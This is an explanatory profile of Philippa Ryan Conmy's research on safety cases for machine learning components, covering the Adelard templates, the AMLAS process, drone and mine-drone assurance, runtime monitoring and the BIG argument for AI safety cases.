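# Philippa Ryan Conmy on safety cases for machine learning

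## Ryan's career and the safety case templates she co-wrote at Adelard

Philippa Ryan, who also publishes as Philippa Ryan Conmy, is a safety engineer at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. She works on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plant, defence equipment and medical devices, among other systems. Ryan's recent work, nearly all of it joint, concerns what such an argument should look like when part of the system is a machine learning (ML) component, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than a written specification.

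Ryan took a first degree in maths and music and a master's in computer science and artificial intelligence, both at Leeds, according to the University of York's *Dr Philippa Ryan* page. In her first graduate job, at Leeds General Infirmary, she worked on compressing digital mammograms without losing diagnostic detail. In the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024) she traces her interest in safety to that job, when a terabyte drive filled a room and patient safety limited how much data anyone could discard. She then did a PhD at York on avionics software safety. Her early research there includes Bate and Conmy's *Safe Composition of Real Time Software*, on safety analysis for modular software. She went on to work in industry as a safety assessor and consultant on aircraft, ships, medical devices and cars. At the London consultancy Adelard she co-wrote an article (2019) and a set of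 templates (2021) on safety cases for ML. She has since returned to York, and the university's *Our team* page lists her as Lloyd's Register Foundation Senior Research Fellow. She also used to chair the Safety-Critical Systems Club's group on autonomous systems. On its *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* page, the club presents the group's guidance as a first step towards recognised good practice.

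### What a safety case has to show

Work on a safety case starts with hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to harm to people or the environment. Engineers list the hazards, look for their causes, and add controls that remove a cause or reduce its effects. The risk that remains after all reasonable measures is called the residual risk. Someone has to accept it, usually a regulator or a "duty holder", the person who answers for the risk.

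In British practice, the reviewer checks that the risk is tolerable and, more demandingly, that it is as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, the Adelard report that Ryan co-wrote, that the second test requires any practicable control that would reduce the risk, whether it is a design change or an operating rule. Cost and time help determine what is practicable. The report gives millions of miles of road testing as an example of a measure that would reduce uncertainty but would not be practicable.

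ML fits badly into this scheme. Engineers use ML to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so a reviewer has no complete statement of correct behaviour to check the component against. Examining the component's internal workings does not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that traditional assurance needs near-complete understanding of how critical parts work, while a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights that training adjusted by trial and error. A reviewer might then fall back on agreed good practice, but in 2021 there were few standards for autonomous systems and hardly any experience of using them. That has improved, at least for cars, since an international working group under Simon Burton, now Ryan's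 colleague at York, developed the standard ISO PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles.

### Why standards and test miles fall short

*Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019), which Ryan wrote with Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, starts from the two usual ways of justifying complex software. One is to comply with standards, which provides little justification when nobody has validated the standards for the technology. The other, "drive to safety", is to accumulate trial miles and operating experience until there is enough evidence that the system is safe. They think this is unlikely to work by itself, especially when security is considered. An attacker can look for situations the trials missed, so a clean record is weak evidence that the system will withstand an attack.

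Bloomfield and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, later used arithmetic to argue that testing alone is not enough. If a system has run for n hours without failure and we know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running another n hours without failure. Airliners must have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing for that long would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. Aircraft still meet the standard because their makers have reasons to believe the design is sound before testing begins.

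The 2019 proposal is to argue directly for the desired behaviour, using any relevant evidence. The team tried this on an experimental autonomous vehicle. They worked down from broad claims about the vehicle and up from the evidence that existing techniques could supply, and looked for gaps between the two.

The first gap was in requirements. Developers of autonomous vehicles often build a trial platform before they settle its eventual use. But how much trust a component needs depends on that use, and a city-wide transport service needs much more trust than a demonstration does. Similarly, developers tend to add security late, and most ML systems had been built without systematic attention to it.

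The verification gap is more technical. Researchers had put much effort into "pointwise robustness". A classifier has this property at an input x if every input within a small neighbourhood of x gets the same label. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that proofs of it justify much confidence. The size of the neighbourhood is arbitrary, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs the vehicle will meet. An attacker could also cover up a stop sign instead of making subtle changes to pixels. Other formal methods apply to more kinds of behaviour but need a precise specification, which perception lacks.

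The most concrete result concerns ordinary programming. The team ran static analysis, which inspects code without executing it, on YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program. They found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero and memory operations with no check on the data, which could load wrong but plausible weights into the network. They give types of fault and no evidence that any of them had ever misled a vehicle. Still, it shows that some of the risk in an ML component is plain software trouble of a kind that existing tools can catch. (The authors went too far in adding that no static analysis tools existed for Python; type checkers for the language were already in use.)

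"Disruptive" may therefore overstate the change. *The Safety of Autonomy*, a later York article by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, including Ryan, makes the milder claim that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes but does require supplementing them, above all where ML does the perceiving and deciding.

### The parts of the templates

The 2021 templates put the approach into a form an engineer can use. Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, paid for them. They assume two modest, unarmed systems: a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone. Ryan and her co-authors compare two sorts of template. One is like a legal form for a will, where the thinking is done and the user only fills in the names. Theirs is scaffolding, and each diagram comes with pages of discussion about what could go wrong.

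The notation is claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), which breaks a top claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. To stop people from joining boxes however they like, CAE allows five kinds of step, called blocks:

- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts. The templates split "the system meets its safety requirements" into meeting them at deployment and meeting them in future.
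- **Substitution** swaps a claim about one object for a claim about an equivalent one, as when a test on one vehicle stands for an identical second vehicle.
- **Concretion** makes a vague claim exact, for instance by turning "adequately safe" into a stated accident rate.
- **Calculation or proof** derives a value in the claim from other values.
- **Evidence incorporation** attaches a document or result to a claim that it directly supports.

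Each step also has a side claim, which gives the reason the step is legitimate. Much of the reasoning is in these side claims. If a diagram places two claims under a third, for example, the side claim has to show why the two are enough to support it.

The diagram records doubts as defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim or to believe that it is false. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. An *undercutting* defeater removes a reason for believing the claim, though the claim may still be true. Safety engineers have always considered such doubts, but mostly in their heads. Here each doubt becomes a node that somebody must answer with evidence, accept or dismiss with a reason. To collect doubts, Adelard ran two workshops in the summer of 2020, one on requirements and one on sensors and monitors.

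Five templates cover the life of the system. The requirements template addresses whether the safety requirements are well-defined, complete and valid, where "valid" means that meeting them would bring the risk down to an acceptable level. For an ML component, Ryan and her co-authors treat the training data as most of the detailed requirements, since the data determines what the component will do. The quality of labels and the spread of examples therefore become questions about requirements. One defeater has no full answer. Engineers can trace a requirement to a batch of training images and a set of tests, but not to the part of the network that fulfils it, so they can show that particular cases work but not that all do. The suggested response is more testing or a narrower requirement.

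In the hazard analysis template, the claims cover the analysis's inputs (risk criteria, method, qualified people) and outputs (scenarios, causes, controls). Likelihood is awkward to assess because a conventional risk table might define "remote" as a one in 100,000 chance of failure over a year, while an ML developer reports the share of test images that the network got right, and only some of the network's mistakes are dangerous. Autonomy also removes a familiar control, because there may be no operator to step in.

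The sensor template supports its claim with real and simulated trials, which show how the component behaves, and with the development record, which covers the choice of algorithm, the software tools, the data and the training process. The template for later change covers whether the agreed changes are the right ones, whether engineers carry them out correctly, and whether the organisation can keep doing both for years, including when vehicles with different software versions share a road. The safety monitor template is easiest to follow in an example.

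### A traffic light, a doubt and three guards

In the report's example, an autonomous vehicle uses YOLO to detect traffic lights in images from its camera. One of the example claims is that the software correctly identifies the lights in 87% of images that contain them. The evidence is a test in which the software found at least 87% of the real lights (its recall) and at least 85% of the lights it reported were real (its precision). A second claim is also needed, that the lights in the test images are representative of those on the vehicle's route.

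The companion claim is open to an undercutting defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a YOLO detector that scored an average precision of 0.85 on German images, 0.55 on Brazilian ones and 0.51 on an American set. These results take away the reason for expecting 87% on the vehicle's own streets, though they don't show that its detector will fail there. Logs showing that the detector missed half the lights on those streets would be a rebutting defeater.

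The reply adds information and narrows the claim. When researchers gave the same kind of detector satellite positioning and a map of where to expect lights, it identified 96% of red lights within 100 metres. The example claim is now that the system identifies 95% of traffic lights in the city of Vitoria, with 60% confidence, and that the vehicle drives itself only in Vitoria and with up-to-date maps. This is a much smaller claim than the original, and 60% is not much confidence. According to the paper, the underlying study also gave little detail about its test conditions. More reassuringly, most of the detector's errors were missed lights rather than confusions of red with green, and most occurred at long range, so the vehicle could treat any expected light it fails to see as red.

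Judging by the report's tracking data, a light missed in one frame may also be missed in the next. A leading pedestrian tracker had a recall of 0.756, so it missed about 24% of appearances, and it lost 21.9% of the people it should have followed for most of the time they were in view. If misses fell at random from frame to frame, hardly anyone would stay lost for long. The software seems to keep missing the same people, and if so, extra frames help less than you would expect from the simple calculations.

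The sensor therefore needs a safety monitor, a separate part of the system that watches an ML component and triggers a safe response when set limits are passed, such as slowing down, stopping or returning to the start. The template divides the monitoring among three guards.

The **environment guard** checks whether the sensor can handle the current conditions. A photocell can detect that the light is too poor, and a geofence can keep the vehicle inside Vitoria. Subtler changes are harder to detect. One method trains the network to output a confidence value c along with its prediction P. Training then scores the blend cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the true answer. A low c on a hard image moves the blend closer to T and reduces the error, but a penalty on low values stops the network from lowering c on every image. Because c is not a probability, engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing,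 and find it again whenever the model changes.

The **health guard** checks for signs that the network itself is not working reliably. It can make many copies of an image, change mainly the features that most influence the answer, and count how many copies still get the same label. If small changes flip "red" to "green", the original answer is not very trustworthy. This method can miss unfamiliar scenes because the network may give the same wrong answer to every copy, so it cannot replace the environment guard.

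The behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with fixed bounds. If the map shows a light ahead and the camera detects none, a rule can cap the vehicle's speed.

Ryan and her co-authors keep ML out of the guards in their example, because a guard must be trusted more than the component it guards. The learned confidence value fits poorly with that choice, since it comes from the network being guarded, and they concede that it would probably not be independent enough to serve as a monitor on its own. Other defeaters apply to the whole arrangement. Fog can blind the sensor and the guard together. A guard that keeps braking unnecessarily in traffic creates a new hazard. A network's output can also swing wildly within the permitted bounds, in which case the monitor may not react at all.

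### How many miles a reliability claim needs

If the developers have no prior knowledge of the whole vehicle's failure rate, they need roughly 3/p miles without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that its chance of failure per mile is at most p. The report's appendix gives a rate of 4.7 crashes per million miles for American drivers, so showing that the vehicle at least matches this rate would take about 640,000 crash-free miles.

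The authors' way of reducing the mileage is conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what the developers already have reason to believe. Let F be the prior distribution over x, the unknown chance of failure per mile. A vehicle gets through n miles without a failure with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. After n failure-free miles, the confidence that x is at most p is therefore

$$\frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad A = \int_{x \le p} (1-x)^n\,dF, \qquad B = \int_{x > p} (1-x)^n\,dF$$

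Here A covers the failure rates that satisfy the claim and B covers those that do not, with each rate weighted by how well it fits the clean record.

Nobody knows the full distribution F, so the method needs only a statement such as "the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with probability 0.9" and a lower bound on the rate. It then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits both. The report plots the failure-free miles required for stated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

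A case worked by hand shows how much depends on the prior. Suppose the claim is a failure rate of at most 2 in 10,000 miles. The least favourable distribution puts the favourable probability exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the remainder just above 2 in 10,000. With a prior of 0.9, about 7,500 failure-free miles are enough. With a prior of 0.1, it takes about 51,000, more than the roughly 15,000 that ordinary statistics would require with no prior. So the method helps only developers who already have good grounds for confidence, and for an ML component those grounds are what the reviewer is questioning.

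All the miles must also come from the same version of the software. Models of how reliability grows across versions can show a trend but cannot replace fresh testing. Ryan and her co-authors doubt that data from earlier versions can support a claim about a retrained ML component.

Public road data did not solve this problem. California makes companies report "disengagements", when the system hands back control or the backup driver takes over. From 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles, the report suggests that a safety case might claim, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 89 crashes per million miles. A limit that high makes sense only if nearly every disengagement counts as a crash, but simulations by Google's Waymo suggested that about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. A note to the same claim gives the human crash rate as about 2 per million miles,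 but the appendix gives 4.7. On either figure, the rate that the data could support was at least about 19 times the human rate.

### Confidence once the doubts are in

The templates do not cover human operators or the platforms on which ML runs. Ryan and her co-authors had not yet applied them to a specific vehicle or settled how to draw a defeater that another defeater counters. Such material is still in demand. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), which records a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, again presents reusable assurance patterns as something to build.

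The largest open question is how to calculate confidence. In the template, a claim starts with some confidence, defeaters add doubt, and a "calculus of confidence" should return a new value. The report calls this calculus "very much a research topic". For most situations, it relies on judgement instead. Engineers work on each defeater until they no longer consider it significant, and then treat the original confidence as restored. The weak point is the list of defeaters. A reviewer's distrust of the people who drew it up is a further doubt, and the report warns that pursuing such doubts can add complexity out of proportion to their worth.

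*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a scheme that writes confidence in a case as x|y, meaning that x of y defeaters (doubts about the case) have been resolved. Confidence rises with x, but the scheme does not define by how much. The count also doesn't reflect how serious each defeater is. A case with 9 of 10 resolved could be worse than one with 5 of 10 if the first case's unresolved defeater is that the brakes may not work.

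Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, which *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced and on which the templates already drew, calls for explicit reasoning and a systematic search for defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a later form of the framework, in which they hold that confidence cannot be reduced to one measurement. A reviewer should instead examine the positive case, the attempts to defeat it, and the remaining doubts, which somebody must explicitly accept. The framework therefore does not supply the calculus that the templates left blank, and amounts to an argument that no single formula could.

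*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording why each defeater is there, what it assumes and how much it could harm the argument. But judgement needs a written justification too. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers report that Google DeepMind listed important defeaters and maintained that its safety case would hold anyway, without estimating the residual risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

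Bloomfield and Rushby take a more pessimistic view of ML than the one in the templates. They accept that conservative Bayesian inference works for conventional systems, where sound engineering supplies the prior, but warn that systems with ML may not be eligible for it because the traditional methods for justifying a prior do not suit them. They prefer to trust the ML component as little as possible and to rely on guards, in layers if necessary, that end in conventional software. They also recognise that a guard that must know where other cars are may itself need ML to detect them.

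## How AMLAS works and how Ryan applied it to drones

If the guards may need ML too, someone still has to write a convincing safety case for an ML component. The Adelard templates suggest a structure for one. But in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) object that the templates, like several similar proposals, give no guidance on linking ML developers' work to the boxes in the argument. Their answer is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage process for building the safety case while the developers build the component.

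The same six York researchers wrote the original version of AMLAS, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), and the 2025 journal article. Ryan is not an author of either. She has applied the method to a learned flight controller and worked on two related problems: how far engineers can trust a simulation, and how they can tell that a safety case is no longer true once the system is in use.

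AMLAS is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples before deployment. Paterson and colleagues intend it for conventional components such as image classifiers, not generative models such as large language models.

### The six stages

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a diagram with blanks that the team fills in from its own documents. The diagrams use Goal Structuring Notation, which resembles CAE but calls claims "goals". Together, the completed patterns form the safety case for the component.

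| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. ML requirements | The component's safety requirements; system and environment descriptions | ML safety requirements; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results |
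| 4. Model learning | ML safety requirements; development data; internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model; ML safety requirements; verification data | Verification results; a justification of the data |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; platform specification | A log of assumptions; a platform validation report; integration test results |

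Paterson and colleagues take an illustrative component through all six, an object detector that has to find stop signs for a self-driving car.

In **scoping**, the team first decides how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and estimates how many it will meet in that distance. These two numbers give an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so the team then works out in how many of them the detector must find the sign, and from how far away, for the car to stop comfortably. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames once the sign is within 80 metres. It may report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

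These figures depend heavily on how errors are spread across frames. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false alarm rate would allow a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so the car has to detect a sign in several frames before it brakes. If misses were independent, a detector with a 5% miss rate would miss a sign in three given frames in a row only once in 8,000 times. But the tracking data in the Adelard report suggested that misses cluster on the same objects. A 5% miss rate is much more dangerous when the detector misses the same signs in every frame than when the misses are scattered across all signs.

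The **ML requirements** stage turns all this into quantities that developers can train and test for. AMLAS expects at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, which is how well performance holds up when inputs differ somewhat from the training data. For performance, the example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false alarms and how accurately the detector draws a box around each sign. Box accuracy is the area shared by the drawn box and the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. The mean average precision must be at least 0.90, and must not fall below that across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. Domain experts then review the requirements, or the team simulates a car that meets them and checks whether it behaves safely.

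This looks like the weakest step in the example. Two detectors can both score 0.90 while one misses more signs and the other raises more false alarms, so the score alone doesn't guarantee that a detector meets the 95% and 1% limits. Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold can rarely capture safety. They ask the team to show that the chosen score satisfies all three original requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

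For the **data** stage, the team writes requirements on four properties:

- **Relevance** is how well the data matches the car's equipment and surroundings. The example images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. This may not be enough, given how much worse the detector in the Adelard report did outside Germany.
- **Accuracy** mostly concerns labels. Each box must contain the whole stop sign even if something hides part of it, so the team trains its labellers and checks a random sample of their work.
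- **Balance** requires equal numbers of each kind of sign. Wildlife warnings are scarce, so the team merges them into one class, and it discards surplus speed limit signs.
- **Completeness** requires examples of every viable combination of conditions. The listed levels allow up to 1,728 combinations. Heavy rain turns out to be too rare in the data, and the team adds synthetic images of it.

The team then divides its data by purpose. Developers train on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. They do not have access to the verification data, which must be collected independently of them.

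In **model learning**, the example team chooses YOLO because others have already used it for driving, and starts from the weights of a network trained for an autonomous truck. The development log records these choices, the reasons for them and any known problems, which should include memory faults like those the Adelard team found in YOLO's code. Training involves chance, so it produces many different candidates. From those that pass, the team picks one such that no other candidate is better than it on both misses and false alarms. A candidate that fails gets more training, and the failure may also show that the developers need more data.

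In **verification**, the team tests the chosen model on data that deliberately over-represents difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The team can also prove some properties mathematically. The tool DeepCert combines a model of fog with the neural network and finds a fog level below which no image in the verification set gets a wrong label. In an illustrative plot, the detector's score drops below 0.90 once fog exceeds 0.5 on the tool's scale. If the car will only drive in thinner fog, the model meets the robustness requirement. Otherwise the team goes back to the requirements, the data or both.

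A proof of this kind is more useful than the pointwise robustness that Ryan and her Adelard colleagues criticised, because cars do encounter fog. The proof still covers only the images in the set and only fog that matches the model. Paterson and colleagues add that formal methods do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

**Deployment** checks that the component still works in the real system. The example detector has to run on a small onboard computer with TensorFlow Lite, a library that stores the network's weights less precisely than the version used in development. This could make detection worse, so the team repeats the verification tests on the onboard computer. Deployment also requires monitors to detect when conditions fall outside the range the safety case covers.

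Problems found in use can send a team back to the beginning. One team that had followed AMLAS for a prostate cancer diagnostic tool had to revisit its hazard analysis after use of the tool revealed hazards that the design work had missed, including cases where the tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue. Revisiting the analysis matters because AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. The scoping argument includes the explicit assumption that these requirements are right, which has to be defended in the safety case for the whole system.

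### What the applications of AMLAS show

Paterson and colleagues cite several more uses of AMLAS. One team applied it to the "AI Clinician", which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. They found the first two stages hardest, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. Borg and colleagues applied it to automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and also stressed context and requirements. A wildfire alert system went through the full process, with an argument based on two hazards: missing a real fire and reporting a false one.

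This is decent evidence that different teams can follow the process, particularly because Borg's study was independent of York. None of this work compares accident rates with and without AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues describe the support so far as "some evidence of applicability", and their further case studies will give qualitative insights into whether the method is feasible and produces a clear safety case.

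### A learned flight controller and the reality gap

Ryan's most direct work with AMLAS was a project with the company Luffy AI on an ML flight controller for drones that inspect offshore wind farms. *Bridging the Reality Gap*, a 2024 paper from the project, is named after the difference between a simulation and the world it represents. In her University of York interview, Ryan describes the project as a real-world application of AMLAS to reinforcement learning, focused particularly on how simulation can support the safety process. She says it was technically difficult to assure the controller across enough hazardous scenarios, and difficult on the regulatory side to find a framework that would allow anyone to deploy it.

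Reinforcement learning fits AMLAS awkwardly because there is no fixed set of labelled examples to examine in the data stage. Instead, the software, called an agent, tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn more reward. This usually takes an enormous number of attempts, and early ones can wreck a drone, so developers tend to train the agent in simulation.

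Five of Ryan's York colleagues have since adapted the process to reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. It treats the simulator as the source of data and applies the same four properties to it. The simulator is accurate if it reproduces real dynamics, complete if it covers the operating environment, and relevant if its sensor readings resemble those of the deployed machine. Balance depends on the training plan, which has to make the agent explore and revisit situations often enough to learn from them.

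The requirements change too. A single steering command is rarely safe or unsafe in itself, so Imrie and colleagues judge sequences of actions. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo. One common way to train for such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process, which looks for the policy π that solves

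$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

r is the reward at each step, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, c is the cost of a violation and d is the permitted total. But the limit applies to the average across trips. If developers set c to 1 for each step in a damaging zone and d to 20, a vehicle that spent 40 steps there on half its trips and none on the rest would pass, even though half its trips broke the safety requirement. So the developers still have to verify the original requirement separately.

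According to the University of York's *Using simulation* guidance, how faithful a simulation has to be depends on its use. A simulation for testing sensors, for example, has to match raw sensor data in detail. Small differences in set-up can also matter. In *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024) moved a reinforcement learning drone controller from simulation to real flights. Its actions appeared to counteract disturbances correctly, but attitude control differed from the simulation. The researchers point to a flight mode in which the real drone turned to face its next waypoint.

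### Bringing a drone home through a mine

Ryan encountered the reality gap again in a project with no learned controller. In 2023 York and the Oxford Robotics Institute asked five teams, 34 participants in all, to design a function that brings a drone home through a mine after it loses contact with its pilot. Ryan's team won. According to the University of York's *Assuring the safe autonomy of drones in challenging frontiers* (2023), the organisers built an artificial mine with four corridors, modelled on Boulby, a working mine in north-east England, and laser-scanned it for simulations.

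*Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that surveys freshly blasted tunnels that people cannot safely enter. Many machines can safely stop when a fault occurs, but a drone that lands here could be damaged, and its battery could overheat and ignite methane or coal dust. It therefore has to fly back through dust and darkness, without satellite positioning, on a battery that lasts about 15 minutes. Its camera faces forwards, so its view on the way back differs from its view on the way in.

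They list four hazards: flying too close to a person or moving object, flying under control into a wall or stationary object, losing control, and straying out of the inspection zone. They concentrate on the second.

Their solution is for the drone to record the pilot's commands and, if contact fails, invert them in reverse order to retrace its path. That path is longer than necessary, but it was clear on the way in. Falling rocks can still block it, and dust in the rotors can push the drone off course, so the team derived further safety requirements. Staff must not add or move objects during a flight, and the drone must locate itself using reflective markers on the ceiling and steer around obstacles. If it cannot find a way home, it should fly to the nearest marker and hover, landing only if contact does not return within its operating time. In a separate analysis of internal faults, such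 as a missing command in the recording, the team proposed timestamps and sanity checks.

The team modelled the control software in RoboSim, a formal notation for robot software, and used code based on the model to simulate the drone. This exposed a logic error that had stopped the drone from reversing its commands. The simulated drone also drifted, which strengthened the case for having it use markers to locate itself.

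The simulation was much weaker as evidence of safety. It left out unexpected draughts and had no collision detection for the tunnel walls, although flight into walls was part of the team's main concern. The model still needed work before its simulated behaviour would reflect the requirements for markers, obstacle avoidance and the fallback landing. Repeated runs gave different results, and nobody had assured the quality of the simulation tools. Ryan and colleagues conclude that simulation helped with early design but may provide only limited assurance for a mature one. The study candidly describes the obstacles to a safety case, but it does not show that the drone could safely find its way out of a working mine.

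*SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025), a later York paper on the testing problem, presents an approach for generating diverse test cases for a mine drone, monitoring its behaviour in real time and detecting safety violations.

### Deciding what to monitor in operation

Simulation cannot cover every situation, so part of the safety case has to depend on what happens after deployment. Developers often choose what to monitor based on the available data or engineering judgement. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) propose using the safety case to determine what to monitor.

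The engineers go through the argument element by element and ask what could happen in operation to defeat each one. These challenges are defeaters that nobody has evidence for yet. For each challenge, the engineers state what evidence would confirm it, what to monitor, how to judge the evidence, and what value should trigger a response. In the paper's example, the safety case for a self-driving car includes the claim that the test vehicle represents the vehicles on the road. A new sensor or processor could make that claim false, so the operator has to track changes to the vehicles.

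The example yields nine kinds of evidence. Some come from instruments, such as a lidar that stops sending data or camera images unlike any in the tests. Others come from records, such as a camera that has gone more than six months without calibration or an unapproved software version. These triggers call for an investigation into whether the safety case still holds, whereas the safety monitors in the Adelard templates protect a vehicle from moment to moment. The investigators must either document why the case still holds or take action, such as lowering the speed limit or grounding a whole fleet.

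One trigger is a rate of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles that exceeds the test rate by 10%. The tests in the example comfortably beat the safety requirement, so this trigger gives a warning before the requirement is broken. It would be hard to use as it stands, because a car cannot count the pedestrians it failed to detect unless another sensor or a person notices them. Chance variation would also cause false alarms. If the tests found 10 misses per 1,000 miles and misses occur independently, about 30% of 1,000-mile periods would set off the trigger with no real change in performance. For a 10% rise to equal two standard deviations, the fleet would need about 400 expected misses, or 40,000 miles of driving. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy acknowledge that an investigation may find that a trigger was badly chosen.

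Their method also relies on judgement more than the criticism of other approaches might suggest, because somebody still has to think of the challenges. Its advantage is that each monitor has a stated reason, and a reviewer can see which claims have no monitor. The paper demonstrates the method on simplified examples. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy planned case studies by independent engineers and observation of the monitors in operation, and evidence of better safety would have to come from that work.

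Ryan Conmy, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues (2024) describe a more automated version for a survey drone in *A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone*. They argue that conventional safety cases are expensive to maintain and, for hardware such as graphics processors, often have to be based on the worst possible performance, which leaves computing power unused. Their framework continually updates measures of confidence while the drone operates. It builds on probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state, such as running out of charge in flight.

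They examine two monitors in detail and connect the one for battery charge to the safety case, so that a shortfall in confidence appears as a challenge to a particular claim. This goes further than a fixed trigger because confidence can change gradually as data arrives. But a drone can measure its battery directly, while it may have no sign that a vision network has made a mistake, so confidence in the network would be much harder to update this way.

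## The BIG argument and how far safety engineering carries over to AI

The safety case for the whole system has to justify the requirements that AMLAS takes as given, and show that the component will be safe inside a particular machine run by particular people. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a structure for this larger safety case. Ryan is one of its seven authors, all from York. BIG stands for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded. The structure is meant to cover everything from a small image classifier to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

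A balanced argument weighs safety against privacy, fairness and people's control over their own lives, and the people affected, or their representatives, should have a say in how developers make those trade-offs. An integrated argument links its social, ethical and technical claims, so that engineers who change one can see which others the change affects. A grounded argument ties AI-specific evidence, such as a measure of how complete a data set is, to a hazard, and keeps the effort in proportion to the risk. Grounding is the least new of the three, since safety engineers in other fields already work that way.

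### From ethics down to the model

The argument starts with ethics, moves to the system in its setting, and ends with the AI model, where it branches depending on whether developers trained the model for one purpose or for general use.

| Layer | Main claim | York method | What the layer below receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly shared | PRAISE | A view of which risks are acceptable, and to whom |
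| System | The system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life | SACE | Safety requirements for each part |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets its share of those requirements | AMLAS | – |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | None | – |

PRAISE (Principles-based Ethics Assurance) borrows four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. Justice comes at the top because it covers the trade-offs among the others. Developers have to show, for instance, that no group bears risk without benefit. Habli and colleagues admit that there are few practical ways to turn such principles into requirements. Their example is a robot that helps people dress at home. It can control the curtains, and support staff can monitor it. One privacy rule might be that the robot closes the curtains before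 the user undresses, but the monitoring that makes the robot safer also intrudes on privacy. They suggest writing such rules in a formal language so that software can look for conflicts.

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole machine, in eight phases described by McDermid and colleagues. Engineers first define where the system will work, then look for hazards one scenario at a time, because open surroundings are too complex to analyse all at once. They decide how the system will stay safe in normal operation and after failures, and derive requirements from those decisions. Later phases cover the design, hazardous failures and testing. One phase deals with what happens when the system goes outside its intended conditions, since there may be nobody available to take over.

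Two further analyses connect SACE to the components. One examines how the system's understanding of the world could be wrong, and the other examines which decisions would be dangerous even if that understanding were perfect.

The BIG paper illustrates the handover with the wildfire alert system, whose neural network runs on a satellite. The hazard of missing a real fire leads to three requirements. The alert service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. The 95% requirement can go to the neural network's developers as a target. The three-hour limit also depends on how often the satellite passes overhead, which training cannot change, so the system needs its own argument.

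### A drug dose, from top to bottom

Habli and colleagues do not work through every layer of the argument for any single system. They come closest with a reinforcement learning model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

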